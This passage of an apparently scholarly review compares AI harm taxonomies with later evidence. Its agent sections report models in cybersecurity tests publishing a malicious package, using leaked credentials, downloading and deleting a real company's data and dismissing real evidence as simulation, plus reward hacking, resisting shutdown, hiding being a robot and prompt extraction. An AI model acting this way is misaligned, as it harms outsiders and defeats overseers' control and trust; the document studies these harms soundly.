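The report did not keep to this boundary consistently. It illustrated the risk of overreliance with an invented exchange in which a user says they feel anxious and think they need therapy, and a chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. The taxonomy therefore covered the danger that people might treat a general chatbot as a therapist, but it omitted the detail that the developer of a therapy product would need, such as what the system should do when a user mentions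 suicide, or how to notice that someone has stopped seeing friends because they prefer the chatbot.

The criticism by Tamkin and colleagues applies better to this exclusion than to the choice of the 21 risks. Usage data would show that people were asking a general model for therapy whether or not anyone had designed it for that, and a list that excludes applications does little to help developers prepare for it. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues themselves recommended studying how users and models interact, finding risks in applications through ethnography (close observation of people in their own surroundings), and extending the taxonomy with case studies and interviews.

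### Classifying by what happens to people

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023, preprint 2022), Shelby, Rismani and colleagues studied how computing researchers describe the harms of algorithms. They covered search engines, speech recognition, advertising and many other systems, so language models were only a small part of their subject. They defined harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world, so a worrying test result is not enough to count as a harm.

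They did a scoping review, which maps what a field has written about a topic. In February 2022 they began searching a database of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and "data harm", and found 85 articles after removing duplicates. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of professional and non-profit organisations. They excluded 38 that did not qualify or had no full text, leaving 172. Two researchers read these and recorded each description of harm, and the team then grouped the descriptions, repeating the process three times. They finished recording in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT.

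The result has five types of harm, with 20 subtypes:

- Representational harms occur when a system reproduces demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a social group. In one study, searches for names associated with Black people brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people.
- Allocative harms occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs, housing or loans.
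- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. Speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers in one comparison, and some people had to change how they talked to make it work.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people, or a person's privacy, health or control over their own life. A woman whose car's air conditioning kept failing after a break-up learned that a second person was connected to the car through its app.
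- Social system harms affect institutions, culture, the economy or the environment, for example when automated accounts spread propaganda before an election.

These types describe what happens to people, whereas Weidinger and colleagues grouped risks mostly by how they arise. A false answer and a leaked phone number therefore belong to different areas, even if each makes someone lose their job.

Many of the examples come from users. Shelby and colleagues quote a person who kept seeing advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage, and another who felt excluded because voice technology required them to speak differently. The literature they reviewed therefore contained second-hand evidence of use, from studies whose researchers had already thought to ask about it. Shelby and colleagues warn that there may be many harms that scholars have yet to recognise. Their sources were mostly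 in English and mostly Western, and they did not survey the work of community campaigners.

The review was less open to new categories than its method suggests. Shelby and colleagues included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" among their search phrases because these terms had dominated the machine-learning literature since 2017. They then found a strong consensus on the terms and used them to name two of their five types of harm, but a search for articles that use a term will tend to find people who accept it. They took the six representational subtypes from an existing study of software that labels images, and found no other work in the collection that described one of them, "alienating social groups".

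A forecast could also look more certain when a later taxonomy repeated it. To illustrate economic loss, Shelby and colleagues quote a passage from the 2022 DeepMind paper about how language models could harm artists by producing substitutes for their work. In the DeepMind paper, Weidinger and colleagues had labelled that risk as anticipated. The quotation in the later paper keeps the word "may" but not the label, and it appears beside people's accounts of things that had happened to them.

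### A hiring tool under both schemes

Suppose a company uses a language model to score 200 applications for an engineering job, and interviews the 20 people with the highest scores. Half the applicants are women, and they are as well qualified as the men, but only four women get an interview.

This case belongs under social stereotypes and unfair discrimination in the DeepMind taxonomy. The 2021 report describes almost the same case, a tool that analyses CVs and is less likely to recommend people from groups that have long faced discrimination. It explains that a model learns unequal associations from text produced in an unequal society, and it offers the developer remedies such as documenting the training data or choosing it more carefully.

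The report also cites a real case in which Amazon tried to build a program to rank applicants by their CVs and found that it marked people down for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". After engineers corrected this, the program still favoured men because it had been trained on records of Amazon's earlier hiring, which had favoured them. Amazon didn't have enough data on successful female applicants to retrain the program, and it abandoned the project. The program was a classifier trained for this one task, so the case is an analogy for a general language model, not direct evidence about one.

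A developer who filed the case this way would lose the distinction between kinds of harm, because the same entry covers a GPT-3 story in which the female characters are less powerful than the male ones. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish allocational from representational harm in their discussion, but their list puts both under one heading. The taxonomy also fits less well if the cause isn't a stereotype the model learned. For example, the employer might have told the model to prefer applicants without career breaks, which would lower many women's scores. That risk depends on the application, so strictly speaking it is outside the taxonomy's scope.

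Shelby and colleagues would classify the case as an allocative harm, specifically opportunity loss, and they give systems that rank men's CVs first as an example. The classification would be the same whether the fault lay in the training data or in the employer's instructions. That makes it useful to anyone who wants to know what the applicants lost, but less useful to the engineer who has to fix the tool. Opportunity loss would apply equally well if a prejudiced manager had read all 200 applications by hand.

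The case could also fit several other types. A woman who misses the job loses the salary, which is economic loss. If the scores reflect a belief that women make worse engineers, that is stereotyping. If she cannot challenge the decision, she has lost some control over her life. If many employers buy the same tool, it may deepen inequality across the economy. An analyst who added up the entries could therefore count one rejected application five times. Shelby and colleagues accept that one case can involve several harms, and they advise against using the taxonomy alone to measure how much harm a system does.

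The company could not learn from either classification how large the gap is, or whether its recruiters follow the scores or overrule them. It could measure the model's contribution to the gap by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent gender and comparing the scores. This laboratory test would be good evidence because the model's output is so close to the decision. The company would need its own hiring records to find out who lost an interview.

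Complaints would probably reveal little about bias in the hiring tool, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and can't know how the tool scored the others. A single conversation log might not reveal it either, since one woman's low score doesn't prove bias. The 2021 report calls this kind of bias "distributional", meaning that it shows only across many outputs. A provider with many logs could look for it, but would have to know that the task was hiring and be able to compare similar applicants.

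### From a general list to one deployment

One objection to such taxonomies is that they are too broad. In practice, a company that checked its hiring tool against all 21 of Weidinger's risks and all 20 of Shelby's subtypes could spend much of its time on irrelevant matters such as election propaganda. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* proposes keeping the taxonomies as an index and putting the detail on separate cards, one for each risk.

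A card describes the risk, cites evidence or sets out a realistic scenario, and gives the risk's place in both taxonomies. It also states who could be harmed, how, and under what conditions, and includes a sample prompt with its output. Those at risk may be the model's provider, its developers, people who read or publish the text, or outsiders whom the text describes. The kinds of harm are Shelby's five plus legal harm. An assessor selects the cards that suit the application, tries to provoke each problem by hand, and records which prompts succeeded and which failed.

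A card for the hiring tool might name the applicants as the people at risk, loss of opportunity as the harm, and the employer's reliance on the scores as the necessary condition. The condition field adds much of what the taxonomies leave out. It would prompt someone to ask whether a recruiter reads an application that the tool ranks 150th.

Testing by hand suits some risks better than others. A single racist sentence shows that a model can produce hate speech, but one low score is not evidence that a hiring tool is biased. An assessor might need to compare hundreds of paired applications, and it would make sense to automate that comparison. The paper does suggest varying a prompt and running it repeatedly to see the spread of results, but it favours human judgement, on the reasonable grounds that automated scores can hide new failures and stop assessors from learning about the system.

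One of the two worked examples shows how poorly a taxonomy can fit a risk that emerged after it was written. In late 2022, people found that they could prompt chatbots to reveal the hidden instructions their developers had written. The card classifies this as correctly inferring private information in the DeepMind scheme, and as an information harm in Shelby's. Neither category fits well, because the instructions are a company's property rather than facts about someone's private life, and Shelby and colleagues use "information harms" mainly for misinformation and similar problems. Weidinger and colleagues had mentioned trade secrets, but only ones that a model might reveal or infer from its training data.

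The example gives some support to the claim that use reveals harms that experts miss, since the card cites a Twitter post as part of its evidence, but it is only one example and a fairly mild one. It also shows that a broad category can help people discuss a new problem before it has its own category.

The paper's starter set of cards draws on 13 earlier works, including both taxonomies, and the sample outputs come from tests on models from OpenAI, Eleuther and Cohere, so the set does not come from usage data either. The compilers kept only risks with a documentable harm. This guards against speculation, but it would have delayed warnings about plausible dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. Anyone may add cards later, so the set could come to reflect experience from real deployments if enough people contribute.

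### The evidence behind a newer taxonomy

Chen, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) built the taxonomy in *LLM Harms* from publications and expert opinion, although by December 2025 researchers had three years of experience with ChatGPT to draw on. They searched academic databases for work published between January 2021 and June 2025, narrowed 1,986 records to 200 papers, and interviewed ten safety engineers and policymakers. They cite the more than a thousand AI failures indexed in public repositories as a reason a taxonomy was necessary, but they don't describe collecting cases from those repositories.

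Chen and colleagues drew on the DeepMind taxonomy, among other works, and arranged their own by stage. Their five categories are harms before deployment, harms from a model's direct output, deliberate misuse, effects on society, and harms in particular applications. The DeepMind categories also became a starting point for the AI Risk Repository, a database that combines many earlier frameworks.

This arrangement covers two of the areas that Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out. The first category includes the people who label training data. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 450,000 such workers worldwide, with median pay of $2.10 an hour. They also cite research on trauma symptoms among those who label violent or hateful text. The last category covers high-stakes decisions, education, and professional and creative work, so a hiring tool would now be in scope.

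Chen and colleagues drew up the groups of harms first and then searched for phrases that matched them, such as "stereotype amplification" or "ghost work". This method works well for finding papers about known harms but poorly for discovering unknown ones. It is also unclear what they can say about how common each harm is. They say in the introduction that they recorded severity and prevalence for each paper, but they mention neither when they describe their coding in the methods section.

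The literature had changed since 2021. Chen and colleagues could cite field studies of call centres, audits of errors in clinical settings, research on cheating and learning in education, and Europol, the European Union's police agency, on criminal uses. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had to discuss customer service by analogy with industrial robots, and they marked fraud as something nobody had yet seen language models do. A review of publications can therefore include evidence of real use once other people have gathered and published it, though with a delay. Chen and colleagues' search ended in June 2025, six months before their paper appeared.

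## Frameworks written ahead of AI agents and assistants

Two of the six works that Tamkin and colleagues criticised cover systems that few people had used at the time. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) covers assistants that plan and act on a user's behalf, and that some users might also treat as advisers or friends. Neither group could have consulted much usage data, but some of their forecasts can now be checked against what has happened since.

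### Four marks of agency

Chan and colleagues did not sort systems into agents and non-agents. They named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: people can give the system a goal without telling it how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a human stepping in.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
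- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and the user would no longer decide which papers were relevant. A factory robot may run for a long time without an operator, but it isn't an agent in this sense because its actions affect only the product it is making.

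Chan and colleagues expected agentic systems to spread because automation saves money, armed forces fear falling behind, researchers want prestige and few regulations prevented it. Some companies were already using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, to cool data centres and recommend videos. AutoGPT, an early experimental agent, chained together calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 to complete tasks on a user's computer. However, Chan and colleagues did not claim that systems much more agentic than those then in development would arrive soon.

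They discuss three groups of harm. The first is systemic and delayed harm, in which many small decisions add up to damage that nobody notices at first. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise rents across the United States. They also warn that a recommendation system trained to increase long-term engagement has an incentive to change what its users want.

The second is a loss of collective power. Organisations might hand over decisions one at a time, each for its own good reasons, until nobody could explain or control the result. Or power might become concentrated among the developers, executives and investors who control the systems.

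The third group is headed "Harms yet to be identified", and Chan and colleagues describe two behaviours that might cause such harms. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. A program trained to score points in a racing game drove in circles and never finished the course. The other is the pursuit of instrumental goals, such as getting money, which are useful for achieving many different ends. In one experiment they cite, more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or to try to persuade its operator not to shut it off. They note that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

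### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The tests required a model to hack into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

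In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a document stating that someone at the fictional target would periodically install a particular Python package. The package did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, so the model set out to publish malicious code under that name. Registering required an email address, and getting one required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It eventually found a free email provider and published the package, which 15 outside machines installed. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

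All four marks of agency are present. The testers set a goal without saying how to reach it or which systems were off limits, and no human intervened between the model's actions. The model settled on its plan within about 70 actions, published the package after about 1,400, and was preparing another when the session ended at action 1,881.

The search for cryptocurrency also resembles Chan and colleagues' example of an instrumental goal. But its purpose was to get a phone number for the model's exercise, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. The case therefore supports the claim that agents will pursue useful sub-goals nobody specified, but it is not evidence that they seek power in general.

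Reward hacking fits less well, because Anthropic is unsure whether publishing the package was an intended solution to the exercise. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness combined with biased reasoning. The researchers showed the outputs from the run, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions, and mostly described what it found as part of an elaborate simulation. Chan and colleagues did not describe this failure, in which a system can recognise the evidence but explains it away during a task.

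They also did not consider that a test might harm outsiders. They recommended small experiments and simulations before a system's release, and warned that a test which finds no harm does not prove a system safe. The warning proved correct for Anthropic, which acknowledges that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents, even though it had seen milder forms of both faults. Gabriel and colleagues mention the more familiar worry that a system may stop misbehaving when it detects a test and start again afterwards. Mythos 5 did nearly the reverse, causing real damage while writing that it was in a simulation.

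The incidents also required a human mistake. Anthropic believes they would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Chan and colleagues reasonably defined agency as distinct from bugs, but a forecaster who considered only one of them would have missed this combination. Anthropic is analysing its own models here, and it has arranged for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, to investigate independently.

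Chan and colleagues do not give deliberate misuse its own section in their discussion of harms. Gabriel and colleagues gave it a chapter and warned that assistants could help attackers find weaknesses in software and write malicious code. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Gabriel and colleagues were right about the danger, but they described assistants helping attackers, whereas Anthropic said AI had carried out most of this attack.

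### Dependence, manipulation and trust

The assistants paper has 57 authors, most of them at Google, including Laura Weidinger and Renee Shelby, who led the two earlier taxonomies. The team calls its method "sociotechnical speculative ethics", which means using the best evidence about existing technology to reason about technology that often does not exist yet. They argue against waiting because, by the time anyone knows for sure how assistants affect people, it will probably be too late to intervene effectively. They accept that they will miss some risks and say that experiments and involving affected people could clarify many of their "empirical conjectures".

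In their account of emotional dependence, an assistant designed to converse fluently, remember what a user has told it and express affection may encourage attachment. At the extreme, the user finds the assistant very hard to give up, and the developer or the assistant can exploit that to influence what the user believes or does. The relationship is also one-sided, because an assistant has no feelings and so can't be hurt by the user's anger or loss of respect, as a friend who manipulated them could be.

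The evidence for this part comes from situations fairly similar to those in the forecast. It includes research on social robots and voice assistants, and studies of people who used Replika, a companion chatbot made by Luka. Some users felt guilty when they could not meet their companion's supposed needs. Gabriel and colleagues also cite news reports about a man who ended his life in 2023, apparently after long exchanges with a chatbot about his anxiety over the environment. They put these cases under the heading "Observed and near-term harms", which makes it harder to tell what had already happened from what they thought likely. They separate both from more distant possibilities, such as people abandoning human company for AI.

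The chapter on influence depends more on analogy. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, from manipulation, which bypasses their reasoning, and from deception, coercion and exploitation. People are more easily convinced by a speaker who seems trustworthy or expert, and Gabriel and colleagues suggest that assistants may benefit from the same effect if the mechanism carries over from humans to machines. They also had some direct evidence. In one test, a chatbot that needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, generated reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot. In an experiment, text from language models changed people's views on policies such as assault weapon restrictions.

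The paper briefly mentions, in a long chapter, that an assistant may harm vulnerable users by reinforcing their distorted beliefs. It discusses elsewhere the related tendency of models to agree with their users. A reader in 2024 would have known to look for the problem but would have had little reason to rank it above the many others in the paper. Researchers have since tried to measure such psychological harms in real conversations.

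Gabriel and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant's competence from trust that the assistant, or its developer, has the user's interests at heart. Someone who rightly trusts an assistant to compare mortgages accurately could still be wrong to trust it not to favour the developer's business partners. In the studies they review, trust in robots tended to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual systems tended to start high and fall. Most of these studies took place in controlled settings, and Gabriel and colleagues caution that the results need checking in real-world ones.

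They warn that people may trust assistants too much or too little, but almost any later finding would be consistent with that. They also make a narrower, more useful claim that excessive trust may be a particular problem where users lack expertise. This has some support from the earlier finding that people with medical knowledge were more likely to notice a chatbot's false statements.

Gabriel and colleagues apply the theory of collective action problems to many assistants acting at once. They argue that assistants may produce a poor overall result even if each one serves its own user faithfully. If every assistant in a city booked tables at three restaurants to keep its user's options open, then cancelled two at the last minute, each user would gain a little, but the restaurants would lose money and might start to demand deposits from everyone. The four incidents in 2026 do not test this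 argument, because each run involved a single copy of a model working alone.

### When a companion changes

Gabriel and colleagues discuss people who lose a companion when a company changes its product, but this had already happened when they wrote. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, partly because it did not check their ages. Within days, according to an article in The Conversation, users in all countries began reporting that Replika's erotic roleplay features had disappeared. Some told journalists they were "heartbroken" and compared the experience to losing a loved one.

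The OECD's incident monitor included the harm in an entry dated March 2023, *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features*, well before the assistants paper came out. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy had listed overreliance on systems that seem human, but it had no entry for the loss of one. This is a fairly good example of use revealing a harm that an expert list had left out. The evidence came from news reports and online forums, so it did not require a company's conversation logs.

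Gabriel and colleagues added a more general argument, that people can come to depend on an assistant for practical needs as well as emotional ones. For example, a visually impaired person might not register for a programme that helps with getting around a city because an assistant already does the job, and then have no help when the developer withdraws the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that developers who create this kind of dependence have a duty to reduce the harm if they discontinue the service. This argument applies well beyond the Replika case, and a record of what Replika's users suffered could not have established the duty by itself. Rowe and colleagues later found accounts of lost companions in posts on Reddit.

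### What reasoning could not supply

| Written | Forecast | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Companies will deploy more agentic systems | Products such as Claude Code, a programming tool, now act autonomously | Foreseen |
| 2023 | Agents may pursue sub-goals nobody specified | Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number | Foreseen in general terms |
| 2023 | Tests before release may miss dangers | Anthropic's testing did not anticipate the 2026 incidents | Foreseen |
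| 2023 | None about tests harming outsiders | Models entered real systems during tests | Missed |
| 2024 | Assistants may help cyberattackers | AI ran most of an attack reported in 2025 | Foreseen in general terms |
| 2024 | Users may become emotionally dependent | Active Replika users reported very close attachments | Foreseen, from existing cases |
| 2024 | Product changes may distress attached users | Replika's users had reported this in 2023 | Already observed |
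| 2024 | Users may trust assistants too much or too little | Some users miss false medical statements | Foreseen in general terms |
| 2024 | Assistants may jointly produce bad results | The 2026 incidents involved single models | Not tested |

Forecasts based on reasoning and analogy were most accurate where forecasters could point to a close precedent, such as attachment to earlier chatbots, or to strong incentives. They were least accurate where the harm depended on a particular arrangement of people and machines, such as a test with internet access left on by mistake. Nine comparisons are too few, and some of the results too debatable, to give a success rate.

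Developers could not use either framework to estimate how often a harm would occur, and even the later data make this difficult. The four incidents comprised seven runs, which Anthropic found again when it searched about 481 million transcripts. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a more usable total for a separate case. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. That rate comes from one hacking exercise with the safeguards off, and is very weak evidence about ordinary users.

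The Replika figures have a similar gap. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reports the company's claim that it had two million users, 250,000 of whom paid for extras such as a romantic relationship with the chatbot. These totals limit how many people the change could have hurt, but nobody counted how many it did. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Active users are probably the most attached, so the result shows that such closeness is possible but not how common it is.

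Theory could not have predicted the timing either. A theory of attachment can predict that people will grieve if a company takes their AI companion away, but not that users around the world would report losing theirs within days of an Italian ruling meant to protect children and vulnerable people.

The forecasts were also a poor guide to who would be affected. Chan and colleagues expected agents to often harm marginalised people, or people designers had not considered. The second description fits the 2026 incidents better. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed the malicious package belonged to security vendors scanning new software for threats. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name was similar to the fictional target's, then downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.

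Records can supply some of these facts, but only if someone finds them and interprets them correctly. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. Its July report on the other three, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described them as closer to operational failures. By September the company had concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault, and that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

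## How the AI Risk Repository combined 74 frameworks

By 2024, researchers, governments and companies had written dozens of general lists of AI risks, and they often used the same word for different problems. "Privacy" could refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, or to people's freedom from government surveillance. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected these lists and sorted their contents into one scheme. The first version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) included 777 risks from 43 documents. The 2026 version, published in the journal *Patterns*, includes 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

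The repository is a good guide to which risks people write about, but not to how often they harm someone, because the team collected descriptions of risks rather than cases of harm.

### From 17,288 records to 1,725 risks

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. They looked for English-language works that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Together with references, citations and experts' suggestions, these searches produced 17,288 records.

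Two people screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from the screeners' decisions and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. They stopped after 7,945 records, once the last 50 had contained nothing relevant, and left the other 9,343 unread. This is an accepted way to save labour, but one of four papers that the team already knew to be important was still several thousand places down the queue. The team attributed this to a bug. When they switched to a different model, the paper appeared within the first two records.

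The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74.

The team included only documents that proposed a classification of AI risks that applied across several industries and places. They excluded frameworks for a single sector and studies of a single type of risk. This suited a general reference, but it left out the documents most likely to describe one use of AI in detail, such as a taxonomy of errors in medical diagnosis.

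All but five of the 74 documents came out after 2020. Twenty-seven do not define the type of AI they cover. Another 13 are about large language models and 10 are about generative AI. If one of the 27 warns that "AI may be unreliable", a reader can't tell whether the warning is about a chatbot, a self-driving car or a program that approves loans.

The team then copied out each risk, keeping the original wording as far as possible. A broad entry such as "privacy risks" and a narrow one such as a single way of leaking sensitive information each counted as one of the 1,725.

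### One risk in two classifications

Some of the documents explained how or when AI might become dangerous, while others listed the kinds of damage it might do. Slattery and colleagues concluded that no single scheme would suit both kinds of document, so they made two.

The causal classification has three parts:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk through a decision or action.
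- Intent: whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option for descriptions that are ambiguous or cover both possibilities. The domain classification has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
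| Privacy and security | Leaked or inferred private information; attacks on AI systems | 67% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human autonomy | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human work; competitive races; failures of governance; environmental harm | 77% |
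| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks | 78% |

A chatbot might give false medical advice by attributing the symptoms of an aneurysm to a hangover. If a framework lists false medical advice from a model as a risk, the AI Risk Repository classifies the entity as AI, the intent as unintentional, the timing as after deployment and the subdomain as false information.

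But another framework might describe the same event as a person relying on a chatbot in a medical emergency. The coders followed each document's own presentation of a risk, so they would probably record the entity as human and the subdomain as overreliance, whose definition mentions medical emergencies. A third framework might call the event hazardous advice, which the repository's notes place under toxic content. Because the coders had to choose the single most relevant subdomain for each entry, warnings about bad medical advice could be spread across three subdomains, and anyone who looked only under false information would miss some of them.

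Wording affected the causal coding in the same way. The coders recorded AI as the cause in 87% of the entries on false information but in only 23% of those on overreliance, although both kinds of entry can describe a person who believes a wrong answer.

Three people shared the coding, with one person responsible for each entry. They placed 87% of the entries in a domain and 86% in the causal scheme. Most of the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. The team has not tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way, and acknowledges that coding every entry twice would have reduced errors.

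### What the frameworks mention

The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covered 20. Unfair discrimination appeared most often, in 63% of documents, followed by cyberattacks and weapons, in 60%.

The percentages for whole domains are harder to interpret because a broad heading is easier to match, as with "justice and fairness" in the reviews of ethics guidelines. The highest shares, 77% and 78%, are for the two domains that have six subdomains each. A document counts towards the 78% if it mentions any risk in that domain, such as a system seeking power or misreading a blurred photograph.

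AI welfare risks, meaning the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can have experiences, appeared in two documents (3%). Multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, appeared in five (7%). Slattery and colleagues suggest paying more attention to both in future frameworks.

The 7% figure for multi-agent risks is probably too low. Gabriel and colleagues discussed the joint effects of many assistants, yet the repository does not list their paper as covering these risks. The five documents it does list are all among the 31 added after the first version. The subdomain also seems to have been added later, since the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* describes the scheme as having 23 subdomains. Most likely, the team created the category for newer documents without recoding all the older ones.

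### Counting mentions and counting harms

A category's share of entries depends on how finely writers divide their subjects. Multi-agent risks and false information each account for 3% of the entries, although 37% of the documents mention false information. One report in the collection is entirely about multi-agent risks, and such a report can supply many entries on its own.

Counting documents instead of entries avoids this problem, but the documents are not independent. They include both versions of the DeepMind taxonomy, and the coders recorded each version as covering 13 subdomains. A concern that came up in one of DeepMind's workshops could therefore count twice. The collection also includes earlier literature reviews, whose lists of risks came from other people's work.

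Even without these faults, neither count would measure harm. Writers may mention a danger because it is common, because it would be severe, or because others have mentioned it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity. They found that 62% of the entries concerned risks after deployment and 13% risks before it, and said the right balance would depend on evidence outside their review.

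The AI Risk Repository is less careful when it recommends uses for the figures. It suggests that regulators could address the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions (38% in the results section) through training requirements, and the 42% attributed to AI systems through technical standards. But these are percentages of entries, so a regulator that divided its effort this way would be following how often framework writers described each kind of risk. It might put very little effort into a common harm that few of them had described.

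### The case for a shared vocabulary

The repository is strongest as a checklist, which can be useful without data on how often each risk occurs. A typical framework covers about a third of the 24 subdomains. A company that has adopted one could use the repository to see what that framework leaves out, then decide whether the omissions matter for its product.

A common vocabulary also makes it easier to tell whether two documents disagree or only use different words. Slattery and colleagues compare confusion over terms to what psychologists call "jingle-jangle fallacies", in which people give different things the same name or the same thing different names. They also cite a 2022 roadmap in which the United States and the European Union called shared terminology essential for their approaches to trustworthy AI to work together.

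The team accepts that a common scheme loses detail. Many risks come from the interaction between a person and a system, so assigning them to one or the other is a simplification. The periods before and after deployment are also not fully distinct, because companies keep retraining and updating models already in use.

### Where the categories came from

Slattery and colleagues used best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose an existing framework, sort their material into it, and change it where the material does not fit. For the domain classification, they started from the 2022 version of the DeepMind taxonomy because it was comprehensive and highly cited, and had been updated over several publications. For the causal classification, they started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of the ways AI could become dangerous.

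For the first version, one researcher sorted the risks into the DeepMind categories in three rounds of 100, 100 and 577, and the team revised the scheme after each round. Many risks did not fit at first, particularly system failures, security attacks and competition between developers, so the team added new subdomains and a seventh domain. The other six domains still correspond to DeepMind's six areas.

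DeepMind's labels "observed" and "anticipated" appear in the team's table of starting categories but not in any later version. The repository also has one subdomain for two risks that DeepMind had listed separately: false information in general, and material harm from bad information, in medicine for example.

The team tested whether the categories could hold what other documents contained. The test revealed a gap that led to a new domain, but it could not show whether the categories suited the harms that people experience. Categories that other writers had already borrowed could also pass more easily. For instance, the 74 documents include the assistants paper, which Weidinger and Shelby helped to write.

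Other researchers have since adopted the repository's categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) traces both classifications to their sources and notes that people now use them to sort incidents as well as risks. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses the same seven domains. It credits them to the MIT Media Lab and counts 25 subdomains, but the repository's MIT authors work at MIT FutureTech and list 24. It describes the categories as those used in the AI Incident Database, so its compilers may have taken them from there. A category can thus pass from a 2020 workshop to a 2026 news dataset while each new team checks only that it can use the category to sort its own material.

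Comparisons between frameworks and real cases can also reuse the frameworks' categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers describe in their models' documentation with those in the repository and in reported incidents, coding all three with the MIT and DeepMind schemes. This is a sensible way to find known risks that developers neglect, but a poor way to find harms that fit neither scheme. To find those, researchers would need to build categories from the cases themselves, as Rowe and colleagues did with Reddit posts.

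### Incidents in the same categories

The group behind the repository has also applied its categories to real cases. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, its AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives totals by domain for a version with 1,498 incidents, which makes a rough comparison with the repository possible:

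| Domain | Share of repository entries | Reported incidents | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 24 | 2% |

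Socioeconomic and environmental harm has the widest relative gap, with almost a fifth of the entries but a fiftieth of the incidents. A falling wage or a rising electricity bill usually has many causes and no particular date, so people are unlikely to report it as an AI incident. The gap therefore doesn't show that the frameworks exaggerate these harms. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is also easy to miss, because it happens in private.

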